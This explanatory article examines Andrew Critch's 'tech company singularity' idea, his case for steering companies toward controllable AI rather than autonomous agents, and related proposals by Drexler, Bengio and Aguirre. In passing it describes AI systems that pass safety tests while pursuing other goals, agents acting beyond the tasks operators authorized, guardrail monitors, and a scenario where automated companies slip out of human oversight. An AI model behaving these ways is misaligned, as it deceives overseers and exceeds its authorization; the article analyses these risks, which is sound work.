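# Andrew Critch's "tech company singularity" and his case for steering tech companies to reduce existential risk

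## What is a tech company singularity, and how would we know that one had happened?

A tech company singularity happens when a technology company becomes able to lead essentially any industry within about a year of deciding to. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term on 13 May 2022 in *Tech company singularities, and steering them to reduce x-risk*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong that he also published on the Effective Altruism Forum. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Critch mostly has extinction in mind.

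Critch has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley and was once a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that works on the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-2026 Critch was running a company, Encultured AI, and spending about a day a week at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

In most writing about AI, "singularity" means a point after which machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict or follow events. Critch applied the word to a company instead.

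### The definition

A tech company singularity happens when an ordinary technology company becomes what Critch calls a fully general tech company. Such a company could become a world leader in essentially any industry sector with about a year of effort, if its board and chief executive chose to.

The definition concerns what a company is able to do, so a company that could take over pharmaceuticals or shipping still qualifies if it declines to because it fears regulators or worries about public safety. This makes a tech company singularity hard to detect. It could happen on a day when the company does nothing unusual, and outsiders might learn of it only when the company first used its new powers, if they learned of it at all.

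Because of the one-year limit, a conglomerate does not qualify merely by having entered twenty industries over fifty years. The year starts when the board and the chief executive agree, so the time a company spends building up its general capability beforehand does not count. The company has to be able to become *a* world leader in a sector, but others can lead that sector too. It could meet Critch's definition without owning any other firm, although some summaries of the idea describe a company that acquires most of the world's technology enterprises.

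Critch also defines three terms about AI itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means cognitive capabilities that fully generalize those of humans. An autonomous AGI (AAGI) is an artificial agent that can do essentially anything a human can do, in no more time than a human needs, acting on a directive it determines internally. An AI singularity is the transition from having only narrow AI, which handles particular kinds of tasks, to having AGI.

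An AAGI is defined much like a fully general tech company, as something able to do nearly anything within a time limit, once the choice to do it has been made. The machine itself makes that choice in an AAGI, whereas in a company the choice belongs to people who can be identified and located, and who have legal duties and shareholders. Critch considers AAGI almost certainly unsafe and thinks other AGI could be safe, but people disagree about whether anyone can build safe AGI without also building AAGI.

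Critch measures a company mostly because he wanted a "point of coordination and leverage" that is separate from AGI but still affects how AGI turns out. People already know how to regulate, fund, sue and embarrass companies. He also thinks a tech company singularity could come before or after AGI. A company might become fully general before anyone has AGI, presumably because its employees would supply whatever judgment its software still lacked. It could then use its position to support rules against AAGI, or to develop AGI in the form of controllable products. Critch calls these two possibilities humanity's best chance for survival. The company could also carelessly help AAGI into existence. Alternatively, a company might build safe AGI first and become fully general as a result, or unsafe AGI might destroy the company or the world before any company becomes fully general.

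### What counts as leading a sector

One LessWrong commenter asked whether the definition's list of sectors stays fixed. If the list can grow, the first company to become fully general might create industries that nobody else can enter, and a second company would have to match those too. Critch replied that he meant a fixed, non-recursive test "grounded in 2022-level industrial capabilities". He admitted that 2022 was a bit arbitrary, and thought that 2010 would have given much the same result.

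A fixed list solves the circularity but leaves a smaller difficulty, because "world leader" is a relative term. A company that matched the best steelmaker of 2022 would not lead the steel industry of 2027 if steelmakers had improved in the meantime, and they may well improve by buying the same AI. The fixed list also means that dominance in chatbots or coding agents is little evidence of a tech company singularity, since those were hardly industries in 2022.

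Another commenter asked what counts as a company and as a year of effort. The commenter asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent, would qualify if its directors put 99% of its resources into buying coal companies and it became a leader in coal that way, or if it instead hired away all of those companies' employees and bought their equipment.

Critch left open whether buying your way into a sector counts, but he did say that a company has "chosen" once its board and chief executive agree. If the employees then refuse to go along, the company has failed to carry out its choice and does not meet the definition. This makes the loyalty of the workforce part of the test. A company whose engineers would walk out rather than enter the arms business is not fully general with respect to arms, however good its technology. It also follows, though Critch does not say so, that a company could move closer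 to the threshold just by needing fewer people. The commenter had also asked what separates a tech company from any other kind. Critch thought it made no difference, since only firms that people already call tech companies have a reasonable chance of meeting the other conditions.

### Could an AI company lead copper mining within a year?

The question Critch left open matters a great deal, as an example from copper mining shows. Suppose that in December 2026 the board and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that the company should be a world leader in copper mining by December 2027.

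If Anthropic had to open its own mines, it would fail. A large copper mine commonly takes more than ten years from discovery to first production, and Anthropic would need to make the whole process about ten times faster. That process includes drilling, environmental review, permits, financing, roads, power, water and construction. Better AI could speed up the geology and engineering design, but it could do far less about a ministry's review period or a town that does not want the mine.

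Buying a miner looks more feasible. BHP, usually the world's most valuable mining company and among the largest copper producers, has been worth well over $100 billion for some years. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A full year of revenue at that rate would not have covered half the price, even if Anthropic had spent none of it, so the company would have to pay with its own shares or borrowed money. Alphabet could buy BHP much more easily. Its annual profit passed $100 billion in 2024, and a couple of years' earnings would probably be enough.

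If buying a company counts, Alphabet more or less passes the copper test already, and it would have come close in 2022, when nobody thought a singularity had happened. The only serious obstacle would be time, because very large takeovers need approval from competition authorities in many countries. Microsoft announced its purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it in October 2023.

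That is a good reason to exclude purchases from the test, since a company could otherwise pass by being rich, and Critch wanted to measure something that AI might change. But purchases are hard to exclude cleanly, because any company entering a new industry buys things and hires people. Nobody would disqualify Anthropic for ordering trucks or recruiting geologists. In mining, though, the most important assets are deposits and the permits to dig them, and a company that buys enough of those has bought a mining company in pieces. The commenter's second Alphabet case, in which the company hires everyone and buys all the hardware, is ambiguous for the same reason.

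Whether a tech company singularity has happened also depends on whether a company must be able to enter sectors one at a time or all together. Critch's wording better fits the first reading, in which the board picks any sector and the company succeeds there. On that reading, having enough money helps a lot, because the company only needs to be able to afford the most expensive single acquisition. If it had to be able to lead every sector in the same year, it could no longer rely on acquisitions. Alphabet could buy BHP, but not BHP along with the leading oil company, carmaker, drugmaker, shipping line and bank, so it would need an enormous advantage in the work these companies do. The second reading better fits the name "singularity", though it may set a threshold that no company ever reaches.

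The word "essentially" in the definition could allow an exception for mining, but power generation, steel, farming, shipbuilding and semiconductors also have slow physical steps. If they are all exempt, the definition only requires a company that can lead any industry where the work is mostly thinking, which is a weaker claim and would come true sooner.

### Selling to the miners instead

A commenter who broadly agreed with Critch raised a different difficulty, also about mining. If one very capable tech company tried to become a world leader in mining while another sold AI-based research, coordination and other "cognitive services" to existing miners, the commenter expected the existing miners to beat the newcomer, especially over a period as short as a year. Mining companies succeed partly through skills such as negotiating permits with a particular country's government, which is not a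 typical software problem. The commenter therefore expected highly capable tech companies to take a growing share of other industries' profits without becoming world leaders in mining.

How damaging this is depends on how many companies sell comparable AI. If several do, every incumbent can have it, and an entrant with the same tools and no permits starts from behind. If a single company were far ahead of the rest, it could keep its best systems for itself and face incumbents who had nothing similar. Critch's definition would then describe a real capability even in mining, at least over a few years. In late 2026, several American developers sell models of similar strength and Chinese developers are some months behind, so the market looks much closer to the one the commenter describes.

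The objection also suggests that profits are a better thing to watch, because they appear in company accounts, while an unexercised ability to take over industries leaves no trace. If profit moved steadily from miners, insurers and drugmakers to their AI suppliers, that would show the suppliers' economic power growing even if they never entered those industries. Profits are an imperfect measure, though. A chip shortage can raise a supplier's margins without the company becoming more general, and a company that spends everything on research may report losses while its customers become more dependent on it. A more direct sign would be a company that entered two or three unrelated industries in quick succession, without buying the leading firms, and became one of the top companies in each.

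### When Critch expected it

On 21 July 2021, Critch predicted that a tech company singularity would occur between 2030 and 2035. On 11 April 2022, about a month before he published the post, he revised this to between 2027 and 2033. The post gives no probabilities for either range, so if no company qualified by the end of 2033, the forecast would be wrong, but readers couldn't tell how surprised Critch should be.

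Critch later made a more precise forecast of AGI in an Effective Altruism Forum post of 12 October 2024 about his move into healthcare technology. He gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive in 2025 and an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. He based this on the number of separate ways he thought developers could build it, and said he did not expect debate to change his mind. The post also gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction, which are high. No system clearly fitted his definition of AGI by the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence against his forecast because he had given that year only a 20% chance.

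The AGI forecast does not replace the one about companies. AGI in 2028 followed by a fully general tech company in 2031 would fit both forecasts, as would the company in 2028 and AGI in 2031. In the 2022 post, Critch saw "some chance" that the company would come first if tech companies kept building systems to be useful.

### How near any company stands in late 2026

No company has shown the ability that Critch describes. The evidence on how close the leading companies are supports different conclusions for software than for nearly everything else.

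Anthropic's revenue grew from $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $47 billion a year in May 2026. Wiblin calculated that, if the trend were naively extended, its revenue would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028. He offered this to illustrate how extreme the trend was, since he had only used a few months of data. World output is above $100 trillion a year. Revenue and output are different measures, but Anthropic's revenue would have to grow several hundredfold from its May figure before it resembled that of a company operating in every industry.

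The evidence on profit, the commenter's preferred sign, is mixed. Wiblin cites data showing that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models, before research and training costs, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, which suggests that customers value the service at much more than it costs to supply. But he also puts the AI sector's capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, and estimates that the new data centers would need about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, far more than they were earning in July.

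The money also comes from a limited range of uses. Radical Blog, a venture investor's site and so not neutral, attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to demand for AI coding and expects biology to be the company's next big commitment. It describes OpenAI's ambitions as sprawling, with video, consumer hardware, chips and robotics among them. Broad ambitions are easy to have, though, and neither company leads an established industry outside software. If they haven't been trying to, that is only weak evidence that they couldn't. Alphabet has the widest range of the three, but Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020. Its AI was far weaker then than it is now, so the next such project may go faster, but it would have to go about ten times faster to meet Critch's time limit.

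The best-known measure of what AI models can do on their own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. Wiblin reports that this length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024, and about every four months after that. By July 2026, the best models were finishing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of standard tasks hard enough to test them properly.

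Wiblin gives several reasons to be careful with this number, and they are especially relevant to Critch's question. The tasks are clearly specified ones in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and a computer can check the results automatically, which is why training on such tasks works so well. The people in the comparison were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate also hides large differences between tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at that level always succeeds on about a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts can help with the middle group, but a company still needs people for the tasks that the model never completes. To lead a new industry within a year, it would have to find a great many people who knew that industry.

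AI does worse at work with less clearly defined goals. Wiblin describes experiments in which models ran simulated vending machines, organized live events, or managed a real café and a real shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July 2026, he concluded that AI still struggled to run a business. These trials put AI in charge alone, whereas Critch's definition lets a company use its human managers too, so the trials don't settle whether a company using both could succeed. They do suggest that experienced managers remain a bottleneck in industries such as mining, where the supply of good managers can't be doubled in a year.

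Stronger models have come out since those trials, and such verdicts have become outdated quickly before. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. So a company that is fully general in software may be fairly close, but it would still need the permits to move into copper.

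## Are controllable AI services a real alternative to autonomous agents?

Critch thinks people can steer a tech company singularity because the company chooses what to build on the way there, and other people can influence that choice. He hopes that a company will get there before anyone has AGI, and will then build controllable products rather than AAGI. His 2022 examples were Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. His example of the wrong choice was a company that lets its researchers train agents "to fight and outthink each other to survive". If safe AGI comes first, people have less left to influence, because somebody has already made the most important choice.

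The argument has three premises: AAGI is hard to control, it is of little use to the company that builds it, and a company can become fully general without it by making useful products. The plan depends most on the second. Avoiding AAGI is no sacrifice for a company that would gain nothing from it, so a little outside pressure may be enough to steer the company away. If AAGI were very profitable, the company would have a reason to resist that pressure.

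The claim is close to true by definition. An AAGI sets its own directives, so a board that wants to enter the copper business can't count on one to help. Critch had in mind agents from evolution-like training environments. They would be good at surviving and impressive to watch but would do little for their owners. But a company would rarely set out to build such an agent. It would more likely try to build a system that follows instructions over longer and longer jobs, and might end up with AAGI by accident.

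### General AI without a general agent

Critch recommends an alternative from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent with goals in the world. He called this comprehensive AI services.

One of his main examples is translation. A translation system takes in one text and puts out another, which completes the task and requires no long-term planning. The system might draw on more history, chemistry and psychology than any human knows, but if developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, all of its computation goes into translating.

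Drexler's collection of services includes the service of developing new ones, so it isn't limited to what people have already thought to build. Suppose a hospital wants a system that plans radiotherapy. One service interprets the request and checks its interpretation with the doctors, another generates designs, and others build and test the candidates. Once the planner is in use, further services monitor it and report faults. The planner never rewrites its own code. Drexler thinks developers can accelerate AI research in the same way, by automating its tasks one after another, so even very fast progress would not require a self-improving agent. And since the collection can always extend itself to a new task, it would be as general as any AGI agent. He concluded that AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

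Separate parts are also easier to check. Developers can test each one alone, limit the information it receives, and have independent systems criticize one another's proposals.

Drexler accepted that a service can itself be an agent if its task is stable and bounded. He also admitted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, that very capable services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them unless others prevent it. An agent with the goal of making as much money as possible could be useful to its owner, at least while the owner can still collect the money, but Drexler thought agents with open-ended goals like this would pose particularly difficult problems.

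### Would customers prefer agents anyway?

The usual objection to Drexler's view is that agents work better, so people will buy them. The best-known version of this argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. A tool AI gives answers that people then act on, while an agent AI takes the actions itself.

Branwen argues partly that keeping people in a process limits its speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. In a high-frequency trading system where a person accounts for half of the delay, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed, and a rival that removed the person would win. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments that let players consult computers, strong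 humans once added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard case or which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one without those choices. An agent can also act as a tool by declining to act, so with enough training the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

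Drexler answers the point about speed, though he is addressing competitive pressure in general. He agrees that competition will push people to hand over fast "tactical" decisions to AI, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. Strategic decisions are slower, and their quality matters more than their speed. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer people several excellent options, so executives and officials would lose little by keeping their authority, and he expects them to want to keep it. Drexler can also accept much of what Branwen says about learning. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to produce a service with a narrow job, and choosing training data is a bounded task too.

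Drexler's division between tactics and strategy fits Critch's definition, since the board of a fully general tech company still picks the industry. But the division protects human authority less as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a board takes two weeks to choose a strategy and the company needs 50 weeks to carry it out. Removing the board would save about 4% of the time. If AI then cuts the 50 weeks to two, the board accounts for half of the total, and a rival that lets its AI decide will move twice as fast. That would be a large risk, and perhaps no company would take it, but by then keeping the board in charge would slow a company substantially.

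### Can AGI stay non-autonomous?

Some readers of Critch's post on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that AGI and AAGI were different enough for his plan to work. One asked whether he thought AGI was safe only under control, for instance in a "box" isolated from the outside world, and became unsafe once it pursued the same objectives autonomously. Another suggested that AGI would become AAGI by default unless developers had solved inner alignment, the problem of making the goals a system learns match the intended ones. Critch thanked a third reader for a correction but did not reply to either of these two.

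His examples suggest that he wasn't thinking of boxes, since companies make products like DALL-E for people to use out in the world. Inner alignment is harder to set aside. It could fail through "goal misgeneralization", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes as an AI learning a goal that produces the right behavior during training and safety tests but the wrong behavior afterwards. A company could therefore train a system to follow instructions, see it pass every test and sell it as a controllable service when it was actually pursuing something else. If the system were also as capable as a human at nearly everything, the company would have built an AAGI without deciding to.

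Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. They support this with individual cases of models taking initiative. These cases show that it happens, but they give little evidence of how strong the tendency is or whether better training could remove it.

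### What agents have added so far

AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and programmers were among the first to use them heavily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated how much each step toward autonomy added to developers' output. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by about 40%. The total gain rose to about 140% with agents that write code alongside the developer, and to 180% with agents that finish a task alone.

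Most of the gain therefore came from agents that still had a person working with them. Going from a 140% gain to a 180% gain means about 17% more commits than developers were already making, which is useful but much smaller than Branwen's argument might suggest. The agents that work alone were the newest of the three, so their contribution may have grown since.

The gains were smaller for finished software. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in later stages such as reviewing code and launching the product, although slow uptake by consumers may also explain the app figures. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so extra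 code makes up for very little missing human work. In their model, even unlimited automatic coding would raise final output by only a finite amount as long as people have to do the rest.

On Branwen's reasoning, companies should respond by taking people out of those later stages, and some have begun to do so in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company roughly reached the goal ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which engineers reversed or repaired changes stayed flat, so the reduced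 human review had done no visible damage. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not assign the tools at random, so other firms may see smaller gains. Some firms have gone further. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

### Carrying out a task and choosing one

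Agents like these are valuable because they need little help to carry out a task. Critch, however, defines AAGI as an agent that decides for itself what to do, and companies still have little use for that. So his claim that AAGI is useless holds up fairly well. But it offers less protection than he hoped, because the same improvements that make an agent more useful can also bring it closer to AAGI.

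Carrying out a task is easy to distinguish from choosing a goal only when the job is small. An agent told to fix a bug has little to decide, but one told to make a copper mine profitable would have to decide whether to cut staff, which permits to pursue and how hard to push the local government. Each of those decisions creates a further goal that no person set. The board's directive still applies, but it determines less of what the agent does. Agents have also sometimes acted outside the tasks their operators authorized, so even a clear instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. People can catch this only by checking the agents' work closely, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers had less time for each change.

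Critch may still be right that useful products can make a company fully general without AAGI. Agents that take their assignments from human managers are products too, and a company with enough of them might enter new industries quickly. But under his definition, the company has only about a year, and because supervision takes time, a board in a hurry would have good reasons to supervise its agents lightly.

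### Two later proposals

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. They think an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Taking away any one of these should remove most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do almost nothing except answer questions.

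It would have two parts. A world model generates theories *T* that could explain the available data, and an inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates how probable *Y* is. In simplified form, it computes

P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory contributes in proportion to how well the data support it. Given the world model, only one probability is correct, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. A real system would only approximate that probability, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an important part of the research still to do.

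Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a set threshold. That could take over some of the checking that people no longer have time for, though the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent. They also point out that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a simple loop. The user asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, has other software carry out the answer, feeds the result back in and asks again.

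Bengio has since moved some way toward agents. He told Fortune (2026) in January that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible". In an April interview with Wiblin, he argued that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has published a formal argument that the predictor will not develop hidden goals. That argument rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover larger agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is now researching. Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, since the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

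Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies more on law than on design. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one of these properties, or with two if they took much more care, but not all three. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for example, is very capable but not general. Critch's AGI without autonomy would be general and intelligent, so Aguirre could accept it as a passive "oracle" that answers questions, if its power were limited. He also cites Drexler's services as a way to build a highly capable system from parts that people can understand.

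Aguirre writes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, require licenses for the more capable systems, and impose strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. A developer who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would escape the strict liability. The caps would also make Drexler's approach more attractive. Building a system out of many understandable parts probably takes more engineering than training one enormous network, and companies are more likely to do that work if the law stops them from making the network bigger.

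## Can outside pressure steer a tech company, and would that be enough?

A company can move toward AAGI without deciding to, by improving useful products, so Critch's plan depends on outsiders noticing and objecting. In his 2022 post, Critch wanted scientists, regulators, investors and the public to shame any company that built "useless/flashy" systems, such as agents trained to fight for survival. He hoped this would keep companies working on useful, controllable systems before and during a tech company singularity.

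### What Critch would tell each audience

Critch would point out to scientists that a system trained to fight for its own survival is of little use to the people overseeing it. He would add, for comparison, that a detonating nuclear weapon is the uncontrolled version of a nuclear reactor, and that a leak from gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, is the uncontrolled version of ordinary pathogen research.

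Critch would tell regulators that uncontrollable autonomous systems are useful mainly for terrorism, that training AI to show survival instincts is frightening and destabilizing, and that many scientists already agree. He would tell investors that such systems are useless except for show, that the scientists a company hopes to hire are turning against them, and that regulators will be suspicious of any company that spends computing power on them. The public needs the least persuading, since many people already fear AI because they can't control it. Here Critch mainly advises against mocking people for this fear, which he considers justified.

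Scientists matter most in this scheme because their opinion is also part of the case made to regulators and investors. Critch wrote that he had found these points fairly easy to make since about 2016, and he expected making them to become easier as AI improved.

The nuclear comparison conveys the danger, but it fits poorly with the claim that AAGI is useless. Governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons because they found them very useful, even though nobody has detonated one in war since 1945. Gain-of-function research is more like what AI companies do. Virologists do it to prepare for future outbreaks, and the main fear is that a virus escapes by accident. Pressure also worked there for a while. The US government paused funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, after a series of laboratory accidents and protests from other scientists.

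The terrorism argument is probably the weakest. Armed forces also want autonomous systems, so a regulator who hears that autonomy mainly helps terrorists will think of military drones as a counterexample. Critch could reply that he means only systems nobody can control, but no company will describe its own product as uncontrollable.

### Companies also steer their critics

A LessWrong commenter objected that tech companies steer their critics far more skillfully than the critics can steer them. For that reason, the commenter wrote, people in AI policy mostly try to explain the risks honestly to decision-makers, and giving companies a new label could look like pointing fingers. The commenter also argued that governments now see AI as critical to national security, and recommended working with people who already know international policy. A reply, apparently from Critch, quoted the remarks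 about steering and labels and agreed with them "generally", but did not address the point about national security.

The commenter's view has some support. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe industry as having extensive influence over the American debate on regulating general-purpose AI. They warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation toward its private interests and away from the public's. Amba Kak, who once advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and co-directs the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for regulation, describes how this can happen even when public pressure is strong. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, Kak argues that fear of AI has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose all regulation, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

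On Kak's account, the public only moved the companies from opposing rules to helping write them. That could still be an improvement if the rules are better than none. National security is a harder problem for Critch, because a government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead has a reason to protect them from the other three audiences.

### Pressure on AI companies in 2026

Nobody has run exactly the campaign that Critch described. The leading companies don't sell agents bred to fight for survival, and critics in 2026 mostly objected to superintelligence, self-improving AI or weak safeguards, and seldom to autonomy itself. The year's events can show whether outsiders can influence a company, but they provide little evidence about whether Critch's arguments would persuade anyone.

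In September, PBS News interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, for *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). Coxon was one of several people warning that AI was advancing faster than developers' ability to make it safe. OpenAI had just announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models. Such announcements give outsiders something to act on, though a company can publish them without changing what it builds next.

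Scientists who stay inside a company can see more, but they also have more to lose. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

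It's unclear from those statements who is right. But if other employees now think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, outsiders will learn less about what OpenAI is building. Critch's hiring argument also gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research, because a company that depends less on a few hundred scarce researchers has less reason to care what they think of it.

Regulators achieved more on paper. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, describes the two best-known state laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum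 fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eleven minutes at its May 2026 rate.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement follows from a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so it isn't yet clear what the auditors will check.

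These measures require or commit companies to disclose more and organize themselves differently. A company can still build an autonomous agent if it describes its precautions and reports accidents. The measures could affect design indirectly, since a company that has to publish its incidents has a reason to avoid them.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. Only the last worry is political, and it concerns construction more than dangerous AI. Expensive capital would slow a company's useful services along with its riskier projects. Investors who want quick returns may favor useful products over flashy ones, as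 Critch hoped, but the products customers pay for include agents that finish long tasks with little help.

The nearest thing to public shaming was a November 18 statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among signers ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

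It is too early to tell whether the statement will change anything that Anthropic builds. It follows Critch's method closely, because prominent people shamed a named company just before it offered shares to investors. The statement's target is different, though, because a self-improving AI could be extremely useful to its owner. The February decision also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it has made. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden of pausing while its rivals continue.

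### Would steering one company be enough?

In 2021, a year before he introduced the tech company singularity, Critch described how humanity could die out without any single company or AI being responsible. This is a multipolar failure, a catastrophe that results from competition among many actors. He illustrated it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, mainly through a story about what he calls the production web.

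In the story, competing tech companies start by selling software that helps managers make decisions. The software soon does most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another, because they can negotiate faster than companies run by people. Robots and software replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous payouts. Eventually, these companies can supply everything they need among themselves.

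People are pleased at first because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts find it hard to identify any harm. Even the boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

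Critch tells several versions of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

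This is a problem for the plan to steer a company. If critics persuaded Anthropic to keep people in charge of every important decision, customers could move to a competitor that didn't, and the process would continue without Anthropic. Critch knew this, and in his 2022 post he warns that a tech company singularity would not make humanity safe, links to the production web story, and calls for companies and countries to cooperate on safety. He also wrote in 2021 that changing one company might be harder than changing the structure it competes in.

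### Would aligned companies still serve their shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, didn't see why the story would end so badly. If each company's AI served its shareholders, the company would automate, trade and grow as Critch described, but the shareholders would still decide how to spend the proceeds, and they would want food and oxygen. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board if things were going wrong. Christiano suspected that the machines in the story were misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, made a similar objection.

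Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is not. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the small errors as they accumulate, but a board that meets its AI chief executive regularly can correct them.

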